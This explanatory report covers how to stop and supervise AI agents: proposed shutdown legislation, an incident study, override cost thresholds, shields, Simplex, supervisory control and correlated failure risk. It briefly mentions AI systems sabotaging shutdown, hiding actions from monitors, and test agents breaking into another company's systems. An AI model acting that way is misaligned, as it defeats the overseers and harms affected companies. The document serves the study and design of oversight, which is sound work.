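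The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the sponsors wanted to give the federal government "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models.

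The power to suspend a pattern of use is the most useful part of the bill for groups of agents. It could be used to stop agents in many accounts that were behaving in the same harmful way, and it would not affect other users. The duty would fall on the company supplying the model. The purchasing company would have no obligations under the bill, because it does not offer the technology to anyone else.

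The bill also may not have covered the Hugging Face incident, although Rep. Ted Lieu argued in August, according to his office, that hacks by rogue agents made it urgent to pass the bill that year. Its definition of a covered incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Lieu could answer that the test was no longer structured once the agents had broken into another company's systems. The bill also concerns technology that a company makes available to others, which may exclude OpenAI's internal research model.

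The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026, according to the U.S. Congress record. As of early October, it had been referred to a House subcommittee and had not become law. IT Brew also mentions a Senate bill from September that proposes an "emergency button" for shutting AI systems down, though that phrase alone does not establish who could press it.

California is at an earlier stage. Financial Express reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September calls for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms for the most capable models, and for independent experts to keep verifying that the mechanisms work. Five days later his office named four advisers. As reported, the order does not yet require any company to install a shutdown mechanism. An existing state law, announced a year earlier (California Governor's Office, 2025), lets companies and the public report potential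 critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but Perez notes that it gives nobody the power to interrupt the model involved.

The laws in Perez's survey also do not specify who may return a halted system to service or what evidence that person would need. Aviation regulators have been more careful. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it set no date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the ban 20 months later, after specifying corrections that airlines had to complete before each aircraft could fly again.

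### Who pays for a wrong stop?

Perez reproduces the stopping provisions of all seven binding instruments, and none of them mentions compensation for a mistaken stop. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such clause either. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order and later go to court, but it would have to obey in the meantime or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. Requiring the company to obey first is defensible in an emergency, when waiting for a judge could defeat the purpose of the order, but the company and its customers would bear the cost of an official's error.

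That cost can be large. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the suspension, faulting the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department then replaced the order with another to the same effect. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, new permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, although the suspension may not have been the only cause.

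If the purchasing manager froze all 100 agents because one had failed, she would face the court's objection. She would have a better answer than the department did, because her agents run on the same model and may well share the fault. But she would still need some evidence that the fault was in the model rather than in, say, one agent's instructions.

Between companies, the answer will usually depend on their contract. If the shipper's agents halt at the purchasing company's request and the freight misses its ship, one of the companies has to pay. A manager who expects her department to pay will hesitate to request a halt. The contract could reduce that hesitation by capping what either side owes for a short pause it requested in good faith.

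### Is the missing element usually legal?

Perez also studied whether harmful AI systems keep running more often for lack of technology or for lack of legal authority. Financial Express, citing the first version of the paper, reported that roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents had "no usable stop". The revised version supports a weaker claim, because in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop (80% of the total), someone could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, or 52% of the total, no means of stopping the system existed, though one was possible.

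The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez took the 1,480 incidents it held in May 2026 and set aside 80 to develop the coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently read the reports on each of the remaining 1,400. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. For the rest, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been feasible. If a stop was feasible but absent, they also recorded whether it lacked a technical or a legal element. Perez resolved differences between the models' answers through personal review and rules fixed in advance.

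Institutions (companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers) were responsible for 209 of the 241 stops that occurred, and built-in technical cut-offs for the other 32. Where a stop was absent, the missing element was legal in 506 of 632 cases, about 80%.

That second 80% depends heavily on a judgement about deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through platforms. A coding rule required the models to treat harm from such content as a legal gap. When Perez reversed the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, the legal share fell to 77% or 68%, depending on how the cases were reclassified. But Claude cited the rule in its reasons for 331 of the 506 legal cases, and if all 331 counted as technical, the legal share would be 28%. Reclassifying all of them would go too far, since a legal duty to take down deepfakes would help many victims.

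The result is the reverse for agents. A stop was possible but absent in 35 incidents involving agentic systems, and the missing element was technical in 30 of them. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they provide very little evidence about systems like the purchasing agents.

Of the study's 120 agentic incidents, 38 ended in a stop and another 35 had no stop available. In the remaining 47, the failure was simpler, because someone had a way to stop the system and did not use it. OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let its evaluation continue was the same kind of failure. The figure of 47 is uncertain because the two models disagreed mainly about whether a stop was unused or absent. Overall, they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60% of incidents, compared with 80% for what had stopped the system. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder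 cases on which they had agreed, and changed five.

None of this measures how often off switches fail, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevents harm rarely makes the news. The study also doesn't count a stop that came after the harm was complete. For example, it records no stop in the case of a security robot that ran into a small child in a shopping mall, even though the mall took its robots out of service within days.

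The legal gap that Perez describes is mostly a lack of power to make somebody else stop. The purchasing company doesn't need a statute to freeze its own 100 agents. If it fails to freeze them in time, the more likely reason is that its software couldn't do it or its manager didn't act. It would need the law's help to stop the shipper's agents, or to compel a model developer that declined to act.

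## When should a supervisor override a single agent?

The purchasing manager can freeze any of her company's agents, but she has to decide when. If she blocked every payment that might be fraudulent, the company would lose no money to fraud, but its factory would run out of parts. Each override gives up some useful work to avoid a possible loss, so the decision depends on how likely the loss is and how much harm a needless override or a missed one would do.

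### A cost threshold

Suppose an agent proposes a payment that is harmful with probability p. If it is harmful and the company allows it, the company loses L. If it is harmless and the company blocks it, the company forgoes a benefit G. Allowing the payment therefore costs pL on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)G. Blocking is cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)G, or equivalently p > G / (G + L).

Suppose a fraudulent payment would lose the company $9,900, and needlessly blocking a genuine order would cost $100. The company should then block any payment whose probability of fraud exceeds 100 / (100 + 9,900), or 1%, which includes a payment that is 98% likely to be genuine. Blocking 100 such payments would delay 98 genuine orders at a total cost of $9,800, while allowing them all would let through only two frauds but lose $19,800.

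*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on software that overrides unsafe commands, compares lifts with fighter aircraft. A lift door that reopens for no reason does little harm, because passengers can almost always take the stairs. But one pilot warned that if an automatic ground-avoidance system pulled an aircraft up needlessly even once, pilots would probably switch it off. The harm from a false alarm would then include the loss of protection on later flights.

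G also depends on what a block does. If a block ended the agent's whole task, as in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, and that task were worth $1,000, the threshold would rise from 1% to about 9%, so the company would let through payments it would otherwise block.

The probability p is harder to estimate than either cost. A threshold of 1% is useful only if the company can tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk. Even if it had made 300 similar payments without fraud, the true rate could plausibly be 1%, because a rate that high would produce a clean record about 5% of the time.

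### Allow, ask or block

The company can also pay for more information before it decides. Suppose a reviewer can phone the supplier to find out whether a payment is genuine, that she is never wrong, and that this costs $20 whatever the value of p. Asking her is cheaper than allowing the payment when 9,900p is more than $20, so when p is above about 0.2%. It is cheaper than blocking the payment when 100(1 − p) is more than $20, so when p is below 80%. The company should therefore allow payments when p is below about 0.2%, ask the reviewer when p is between 0.2% and 80%, and block payments when p is above 80%.

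Reviewing all 2,000 daily payments would cost $40,000. Reviewing only those in the middle range would cost $2,000 if 5% of payments fell there. A review that costs more than $99 is never worthwhile, because allowing and blocking each cost $99 on average at p = 1%, and at any other value of p one of them costs less.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer misses a share m of harmful payments and refuses a share f of harmless ones, the average cost of asking becomes

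20 + pmL + (1 − p)fG.

The table shows how her errors change the range in which the company should ask.

| Reviewer | Harmful payments missed | Harmless payments refused | Ask when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0% | 0% | 0.2% and 80% |
| Careful | 10% | 2% | 0.25% and 7.2% |
| Tired | 50% | 2% | 0.44% and 1.5% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | Never |

The upper limit falls much further than the lower one rises. At p = 50%, blocking costs $50 on average, while asking the careful reviewer costs $516, nearly all of it from the harmful payments she would approve. These figures suggest that a company should block the most suspicious payments outright and send the doubtful ones to the reviewer, rather than send her the most suspicious ones and let software handle the rest. The model assumes that her error rate is the same for every payment, but a person may well take more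 care over one that looks obviously wrong.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, suggest that a company could require human authorization for actions that are high-risk or in which the system has low confidence. They illustrate the idea with an email agent but don't test it. The cost model gives some support for including low confidence. Suppose that, as far as the monitor can tell, a payment is equally likely to belong to a group with a 0.1% fraud rate or one with a 3% rate. The average is 1.55%, so the company should ask, although it would have allowed the payment at 0.1%.

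### Harm that cannot be undone

If the company can reverse a payment, L is smaller. Suppose its bank could usually recall the money, so that the average fraud cost $900. Without a reviewer, the threshold for blocking would rise from 1% to 10%. With a perfect reviewer, the company would start asking the reviewer at about 2.2% instead of 0.2%.

The supervisor should also consider whether the company can reverse the block. An agent can usually submit a blocked order again the next day, so G is only the cost of the delay. But if the order is for the last available stock of a vital part, G is the full value of having that part.

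*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and requires human confirmation for every irreversible action, even one that appears to comply with all the rules. Its test case is a supermarket supply system whose rules count every purchase order as irreversible and require approval for orders above $10,000. Taken literally, the confirmation requirement makes the $10,000 rule redundant, because a person must confirm every order anyway. In the purchasing company, it would also bring back the 2,000 daily requests, including $15 orders that aren't worth a $20 check. Irreversibility is a good reason to use a higher figure for L, but it doesn't make every small loss worth preventing.

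Averages are a poor guide when a single loss could ruin the company. The company can absorb an occasional $9,900 fraud, and over a year the costs and savings roughly even out, but a loss that puts it out of business leaves no later savings to offset it. For harms like that, the company needs a limit that no expected benefit can outweigh.

### Shields

As L grows, the threshold G / (G + L) approaches zero, and the company should block any action that could cause the harm. A shield applies this rule automatically. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues designed one for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Such an agent has to try a bad action to learn that it is bad, which is unacceptable if the action could crash a car.

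The shield is built before the agent starts, from a precise statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of how the environment behaves. An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model permits. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still avoid a violation forever afterward.

Their example of a hot water tank shows why the shield has to plan ahead. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow. Once opened, the valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank.

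A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or check the agent's choice afterward and replace it if it is unsafe. The second method works even if the agent has finished training and has no information about the shield. The agent can also rank its preferred actions, and the shield then selects the highest-ranked safe one. If a purchasing agent ranked three suppliers and only the first was on a sanctions list, the shield would select the second.

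*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) gives a formula for how a shield changes the behavior of an agent that chooses at random among several actions. The shield sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the others so that they add to one. If an agent would choose suppliers A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and A is unsafe, the shielded agent chooses B 60% of the time and C 40%. If no action is safe, the agent follows a default.

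Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four kinds of simulation: robots on a grid, a car driving round a block, a submarine video game and the water tank. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game, the shield prevented violations without changing the score. Overall, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones. These were small problems with clear rules, and the researchers had an exact model of the environment for the grids.

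The agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always corrects them. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of a shield is that it needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. If the model is wrong, the shield may discard good actions or allow bad ones. A shield would suit the purchasing company for rules such as "never pay a firm on the sanctions list", which a program can check against a database, but not for fraud prevention. Almost any payment has some small chance of being fraudulent, and a strict shield would block them all.

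### The Simplex design

While a shield corrects one action at a time, the Simplex design hands control to a simpler backup controller until the danger has passed. It has an advanced controller that performs well but isn't fully verified, a backup that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives the design's age as 20 years. *S3A* (2012) describes the design's principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and mentions uses in pacemakers, remote-controlled cars and aircraft.

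The advanced controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a training flight over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

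The backup has to take over while it can still succeed. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses the term "recoverable" for states from which the backup can keep the system safe. A common method is to switch shortly before the system leaves those states, with a margin based on how fast the situation can change between checks.

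The purchasing company could use this method to keep an agent from owing new suppliers more than $50,000 in total. If a monitor checks the total once a minute, and the agent can commit at most $20,000 in that time, the backup must take over once the total passes $30,000. The backup could be a plain program that reorders standard parts from established suppliers at list price. The company would pay more for parts, but the factory would keep running, which pausing the agent would not guarantee.

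Hobbs and colleagues also discuss when control should return. If the advanced controller resumes as soon as the danger passes, the system may switch back and forth between it and the backup. A "latched" design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval. The purchasing company's restart rule, which requires new evidence and the agreement of two people, would make its design latched.

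Researchers ran a study in 1995 to decide how late Auto GCAS should act. Pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. The purchasing company could similarly show experienced buyers records of old orders and ask when they would have stepped in.

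The backup does not always have to be simple. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace proving in advance that the backup is safe. Hobbs and colleagues explain that in such designs, the backup proposes a route to safety and a monitor checks it. If the backup later fails to find a new route, the system follows the last one that passed. In one of Mehmood and colleagues' case studies, this prevented collisions among groups of F-16s even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands. A purchasing agent could follow a similar rule, placing an order only while the company still had a confirmed way to back out, such as an open cancellation period.

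*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes extending Simplex to physical systems that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI agents. Simplex is harder to apply to office work, because engineers can calculate a car's braking distance but have no comparable equation for how quickly a deal with a supplier might go wrong.

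### The least restrictive supervisor

Shields and Simplex systems are both designed to interfere only when necessary. Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded in the 1980s, defines that goal precisely. Their paper *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* surveys methods for controlling systems that change through separate events at irregular times, such as an order, an invoice and a payment in a purchasing system.

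The supervisor can prevent some events but not others. *Supervisory Coordination of Robotic Fiber Positioners in Multi-Object Spectrographs* (2022) gives the standard definition, in which a supervisor is a function from the history of events to the set of events permitted next. That set must include every event the supervisor cannot prevent.

A supervisor is safe if it keeps the system within its rules. It is least restrictive, or "maximally permissive", if it also permits every sequence of events that any other safe supervisor would permit. In the basic theory there is always exactly one largest set of permitted sequences, because a supervisor that permits everything either of two safe supervisors permits is also safe. In a history of the field, Wonham, Cai and Rudie trace the idea of a unique maximal solution to earlier work on feedback control.

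Suppose the purchasing company's rule is that no supplier may take more than $10,000 from its account, and some suppliers collect payment by direct debit. The company can refuse to sign a contract, but it cannot stop the supplier from collecting after it signs. The supervisor must therefore block a direct-debit contract for $12,000, even though signing it moves no money. A supervisor that blocked all direct debits would also be safe, but not least restrictive, because it would block a harmless contract for $6,000.

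The supervisor in this theory can only permit or prevent events, and the system determines which permitted event happens. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) also lets the supervisor force certain events to happen before an uncontrollable one. If the purchasing company could always cancel a direct debit before the supplier collected, it could safely sign the $12,000 contract and cancel the debit if necessary. A supervisor with more power to intervene late can therefore leave an agent more freedom early on.

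The least restrictive supervisor may not be the one that minimizes losses. The basic theory ignores how likely a violation is and how much harm it would do, so it treats a one-in-a-million violation like a near-certain one. The supervisor also depends on the accuracy of the written rules and the model of the system. If it permits everything up to the last safe moment, a small error in the model can make it intervene too late. It can also be difficult to build. *More on Maximally Permissive Similarity Control of Discrete Event Systems* (2024) shows that an established method fails for some systems in which one event can lead to infinitely many different states.

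### Judging an action by its history

In supervisory control theory, the permitted actions depend on everything that has happened so far. Maurits Kaptein and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI agents in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. They argue that many violations consist of a sequence of steps, each of which is acceptable alone. Reading a customer database and sending an email are both routine, but an agent that reads the database and then sends an email may be leaking customer data.

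A purchasing agent could break a rule in the same way. It might change a supplier's bank details and then pay an invoice, or split a $24,000 bill into three payments of $8,000 to stay under its limit. A program that checks only the latest payment would find nothing wrong.

In their framework, each rule is a function with four inputs:

- **The agent:** its identity, registered purpose, owner and risk category.
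- **The path:** the steps it has taken so far in this task.
- **The proposed action:** the type of action and the data it would use.
- **The shared state:** relevant facts about what all the organisation's agents have done.

The output is the probability that the action would break the rule. The same inputs must give the same output so that an auditor can reproduce the decision. Ordinary access control is a limited version of this, because it considers only the agent's identity and the type of action proposed.

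Some rules give only 0 or 1, while others give a graduated score. For example, under a rule on sending data outside the organisation, an external email scores 0.6 if the most sensitive data the agent has read is at level 3 on a scale that ends at 5. The system can keep a short running record of the facts the rules depend on, so it does not have to reread the whole path at every step.

Rules based on an agent's history need careful wording. One of the paper's examples bars a high-risk agent from external actions unless a human approval appears somewhere in its path. As written, an approval for a harmless email early in the task would also allow a large payment later. The company would need to tie each approval to a particular action, amount and recipient.

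### Combining several rules

Several rules may apply to the same action. Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores, written π, into the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)

The symbol ∏ means the terms are multiplied together. If a payment scores 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 on three rules, the chance that it breaks none of them is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684, so the combined score is 0.316. The system then lets the action pass, blocks it, or "steers" the agent by pausing it to add a hint, ask for approval or alert someone. These outcomes roughly match the earlier choice between allowing, asking and blocking. The same scores count towards a risk budget for the whole group of agents.

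The calculation is correct only if the rules' violations are independent. If all three rules respond to the same fault, such as a forged invoice, and the first two detect it only in cases the third also catches, the probability of at least one violation is 0.20. If no two violations could occur together, it would be 0.35. A supervisor can't tell from the individual scores alone where in that range the true figure lies.

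Adding a rule never lowers the combined score, and raises it whenever the new rule scores above zero. If finance and security each wrote the same rule and both versions scored 0.20, the combined score would be 0.36, although the payment would be no more dangerous. Twenty rules that each scored 0.02 would give 0.33, which is right if they detect twenty unrelated problems but far too high if they all detect the same one. The paper is not entirely consistent about this, since it states that the score "does not grow artificially" with the number of rules but lists as an open problem that many low scores could together block an action that no single rule would. It recommends running new rules without enforcement at first, to see what they would have stopped.

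The combined score v also gives a 30% chance of a missing form the same weight as a 30% chance of fraud, which is much more serious. Kaptein and colleagues note that costs would be easy to add, but leave them out for simplicity. The company could assign a cost to breaking each rule and add up the expected costs, even if the violations are not independent. It would still have to avoid counting the same loss under two rules.

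There is also little evidence yet that the scores work as probabilities. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. It describes software from the company Kyvvu that follows the framework, but the software currently uses the scores as signs of severity because nobody has enough data to compare them with actual violations. A company that applied the 1% threshold to these scores would be treating signs of severity as probabilities.

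### When rules conflict

Two rules conflict when one requires what the other forbids. For example, a contract might require the purchasing company to pay a supplier today, while a fraud rule forbids payments to any supplier whose bank details changed this week. Two prohibitions cannot conflict, since an agent can obey both by doing nothing.

The combined score always favours the prohibition. If any rule gives a score of 1, v is 1 regardless of the others, and no rule can give a negative score to show that an order is urgent. This is a reasonable default for payments, but the company has to write any exception into the prohibition itself.

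Bandara and colleagues divide rules into four layers, which cover all agents, one workflow, one agent and temporary situations. An agent must satisfy every layer, and if two layers conflict, the more general one takes precedence. A local rule therefore cannot cancel a company-wide one. An emergency rule also cannot relax a general one, so a company that wanted faster payments during a flood would have to plan for that in the top layer. None of the seven rules in their supermarket example contradicts another, so the example doesn't test the ranking.

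Their system also relies on the agent to apply the rules. Software adds the relevant rules to the agent's instructions, and the agent then decides whether to proceed, correct itself or escalate. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can answer the same question differently on different runs, and that an attacker may manipulate its reasoning. The purchasing company could let its agents reason this way to avoid needless blocks, but its checking program should apply the ranking again before the company pays.

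Ranking is not always necessary, because one action may satisfy both rules. Hobbs and colleagues compare two ways of combining safety systems in aircraft. One deals with the most critical danger first, so it might avoid the ground by flying into forbidden airspace. The other looks for a manoeuvre that avoids all the dangers at once, which can give a better result but costs more and takes longer to develop. In the purchasing company, the agent might pay the disputed invoice to the supplier's old bank account, if it is still open, which would meet the deadline without trusting the new details.

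A system's main purpose may not belong at the top of its ranked requirements. Auto GCAS prevents aircraft from crashing into the ground, but its designers ranked its requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". It must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. The purchasing company can adopt the same concern about needless interference, but it should not give its agents an off switch, because a pilot who turns off Auto GCAS risks his own life, while an agent that turned off its payment checks would risk the company's money.

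## How can the risks of many agents be added together?

A company can apply a sensible threshold to every payment and still misjudge its risk, because the threshold doesn't account for how many payments might go wrong on the same day. Suppose each of the purchasing company's 100 agents has a 1% daily chance of failing and sending $10,000 to a fraudster. That rate is far too high for a real business, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

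If a company runs 100 agents and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, it would average one failure a day. If the agents fail independently, the chance that none of them fails on a given day is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. The chance of ten or more failures on the same day is about 1 in 13 million.

Now suppose the agents also share a cause of failure. On 0.5% of days, the model they all run on fails to detect a new style of forged invoice, and all 100 agents fail. To keep each agent's overall risk at 1%, its chance of failing on other days has to drop to about 0.503%, since 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.00503 ≈ 0.01. The expected number of failures is still one a day, and the chance of at least one falls to 40%. But the chance of ten or more rises to 0.5%, more than 60,000 times what it was.

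The company would probably not notice the danger in its records. Until the common cause occurs, the agents fail about once every two days, half as often as the independent group. A fault that occurs on 0.5% of days also has a 16% chance of not appearing in a year.

### How much variation remains in a large group

Let N agents each fail with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the share of agents that fail is

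p(1 − p)[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ].

The variance of the number of failures is the sum of N individual variances, each p(1 − p), and N(N − 1) covariances, each ρp(1 − p). Dividing this sum by N² gives the formula for the variance of the share of agents that fail.

As N grows, the 1/N terms approach zero and the variance approaches p(1 − p)ρ. A large enough group therefore has almost the same share of failures every day if ρ is zero, but if ρ is positive, some variation remains however many agents the company adds.

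The common cause in the example makes ρ about 0.5. This raises the standard deviation of the daily failure share (the square root of its variance) from 1 percentage point to 7. A million agents with the same common cause would have almost the same standard deviation. By this measure, the failure share of 100 agents with the common cause varies as much as that of two independent agents.

### Four ways to measure the group's risk

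The company could add up the agents' expected losses, or calculate the chance that at least one agent fails. It could also use value at risk, the smallest number that daily failures will not exceed on, say, 99% of days, or expected shortfall, the average number of failures on the worst 1% of days.

The table compares these measures for three groups. In all three, each agent has a 1% daily risk.

| Measure | Independent failures | Common cause on 0.5% of days | All 100 always fail together |
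|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 40% | 1% |
| Value at risk (99%) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall (worst 1%) | 4.4 | 52 | 100 |

The chance that at least one agent fails on a given day falls as the agents become more alike, because more of their failures happen on the same days. A manager whose bonus depended on days without an incident would therefore prefer the group with more similar agents, even though it can lose $1 million at once.

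Value at risk is misleading for a similar reason. It depends only on where the worst 1% of days begins, not on how bad those days are. At the 99.9% level, it would be 5 failures for the independent group and 100 for the group with the common cause.

Expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 1% of days. With the common cause, half of those days have 100 failures. The other half are the worst of the ordinary days and average between three and four failures, so the overall average is about 52. If each failure costs $10,000, the expected shortfall is about $517,000, compared with $44,000 for the independent group.

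There is also a theoretical reason to prefer it. As Nagaraj and Lee (2026) explain in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary study by two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, expected shortfall is a "coherent" risk measure. The term comes from work by Artzner and colleagues in 1999, and a coherent measure meets four conditions:

- **Monotonicity:** if one group loses at least as much as another in every possible outcome, its risk is at least as high.
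- **Translation:** a certain extra loss of $1,000 raises the risk by $1,000.
- **Scaling:** doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two groups together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

Value at risk can break the last condition. Suppose two independent agents each have a 0.8% chance of losing $10,000 on any given day. Each agent's value at risk at the 99% level is zero, because it loses nothing on more than 99% of days. But the chance that at least one of them loses money is about 1.6%, so their combined value at risk is $10,000. A company that added the two separate results would conclude that it had no risk. The expected shortfall is $8,000 for each agent and about $10,100 for the pair, which is within the $16,000 that subadditivity allows.

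Subadditivity helps most when the company doesn't know how its agents' failures are connected. Each purchasing agent fails on 1% of days, so it fails on all of its worst 1% of days. Adding the expected shortfalls of 100 such agents gives an upper limit of 100 failures, or $1 million, for the group's expected shortfall. The true figure may be far lower, but if the 1% estimate is right, it can't be higher, however the failures are connected.

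The company needs a coherent measure that also gives extra weight to the worst days. Coherence alone isn't enough, because expected loss also meets all four conditions but is identical for the three groups in the table.

The purchasing company also has to add up all the agents' losses for each day before it picks out the worst days. If it picked out each agent's worst days first, it would get 100 failures for each of the three groups. This order follows from axioms for measuring the risk of a whole system, which Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi proposed in research on financial crises. Measures that meet the axioms first combine the members' results within each possible outcome, then measure the risk of the combined figure. The company should also add up only losses, because otherwise a good bargain by one agent could cancel out a fraud against another.

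### A budget for expected violations

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* uses its rule-breaking scores to set a risk budget for all of an organisation's agents. The budget, B, limits the expected total of the combined scores at the final step of each task:

E[∑v] ≤ B

Here v is a task's final score, and the sum runs over every agent and task. A budget of B = 0.1 means the organisation tolerates an expected 0.1 rule-breaking tasks completing at any moment. Within the budget, the checking engine should allow as much useful work as possible.

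This budget is attractive because expected violations add up correctly whether or not the failures are connected, so the company can score each agent separately and take the sum. For the same reason, the budget does not account for common causes. Suppose 100 tasks are running, each with a 0.1% chance of a violation. The expected total is 0.1, exactly on budget. If the violations are independent, the worst 1% of moments have about 1.5 violations on average. If they all come from one shared fault, that average is 10, and one moment in a thousand has all 100.

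Counting only the final step also misses leaks that happen earlier in a task. Suppose a purchasing agent emails a confidential price list to an outsider and then saves a note. The paper's example of a rule against data leaks scores any step that doesn't send data outside the organisation as zero. If the engine allowed the email, the task would end with a score of zero, and the leak would use none of the budget. Counting the highest score in each task would fix this. The paper also leaves open which tasks to end when the budget runs out, a choice that depends on how the company divides the risk among its agents.

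A company could keep the limit on expected failures and add one on expected shortfall. For example, it might allow one expected failure a day and an average loss of $100,000 over the worst 1% of days. The independent group would stay within both limits, while the group with the common cause would exceed the second by more than $400,000. Nagaraj and Lee's framework similarly limits the expected shortfall for reversible harm and separately caps the probability of an irreversible catastrophe.

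The difficulty is that expected shortfall depends on rare events for which the company has little data. Nagaraj and Lee borrow a solution from bank regulation, which is to assume that a bad event has happened and then measure how exposed the group would be. They compare the harm that agents could do in a given situation with the harm that the controls could prevent or reverse:

mismatch = (activation × reach) − (effectiveness × capacity)

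Reach is how much harm an agent can do, and capacity is how much of that harm its controls can handle. Activation adjusts reach for the situation, and effectiveness does the same for capacity. In one illustration, reach is 1 and capacity is 1.5. On an ordinary day, activation is 0.3 and effectiveness is 1, so the mismatch is 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2 and the controls are more than adequate. In a crisis, activation rises to 2.2 because more of the agent's dangerous abilities become active, and effectiveness falls to 0.4 because reviewers are overloaded. The mismatch becomes 2.2 − 0.6 = 1.6, although nobody has changed the agent or its controls.

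The purchasing company could run a simpler version of this test without knowing how likely a forgery is. It would assume that a forged invoice fools all 100 agents at nine in the morning and calculate how much they could pay before someone stopped them.

### The floor that a shared model leaves

Nagaraj and Lee also prove that when agents share a model, the group can have a level of risk that adding more agents does not remove. They split the harm from each agent into two parts. One is a common shock of size M, which hits all agents at once with probability s. The other is the agent's own harm, which averages μ and is independent of the other agents' own harm.

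As the group grows, the agents' own harms average out to μ. The shock doesn't average out, because it hits all of them at once. The expected shortfall of the average harm per agent, over the worst share α of cases, therefore approaches

Ms/α + μ,

provided that s is no larger than α. The expected harm is only Ms + μ. The gap between the two disappears only if there is no common shock.

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, M is 1, s is 3%, α is 5% and μ is 0.15. The floor is 0.03/0.05 + 0.15 = 0.75, while the expected harm is 0.18. They checked the formula by simulating groups of up to 2,048 agents, and the expected shortfall settled at 0.752. Without the shock, it fell towards the expected harm as the group grew. The simulation confirms the algebra, but it is not evidence about real agents, because they chose the numbers for illustration. In practice, the size of the floor depends on how often real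 models have shared faults.

The purchasing company's figures follow the same pattern. If its agents fail independently, an average of 4.4% of them fail on the worst 1% of days when there are 100 agents, but only about 1.3% when there are 10,000. With the common cause, the average falls only from 52% to about 50%. The total loss therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of agents, and going from 100 agents to 200 would raise the expected shortfall from $517,000 to just over $1 million.

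Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring and after-the-fact detection cannot remove the floor, and that organisations should limit their dependence on any single model before problems occur. For irreversible harm, their result assumes that detection comes too late to stop the action. They acknowledge that the result weakens accordingly if reviewers can sometimes block the action in time. A program that checks payments before the money leaves, like the purchasing company's, can therefore lower the floor, as long as it doesn't also accept the forged invoice. Cutting each agent's payment limit from $10,000 to $5,000 would also help, because it would halve the loss from a common cause whatever model the agents used.

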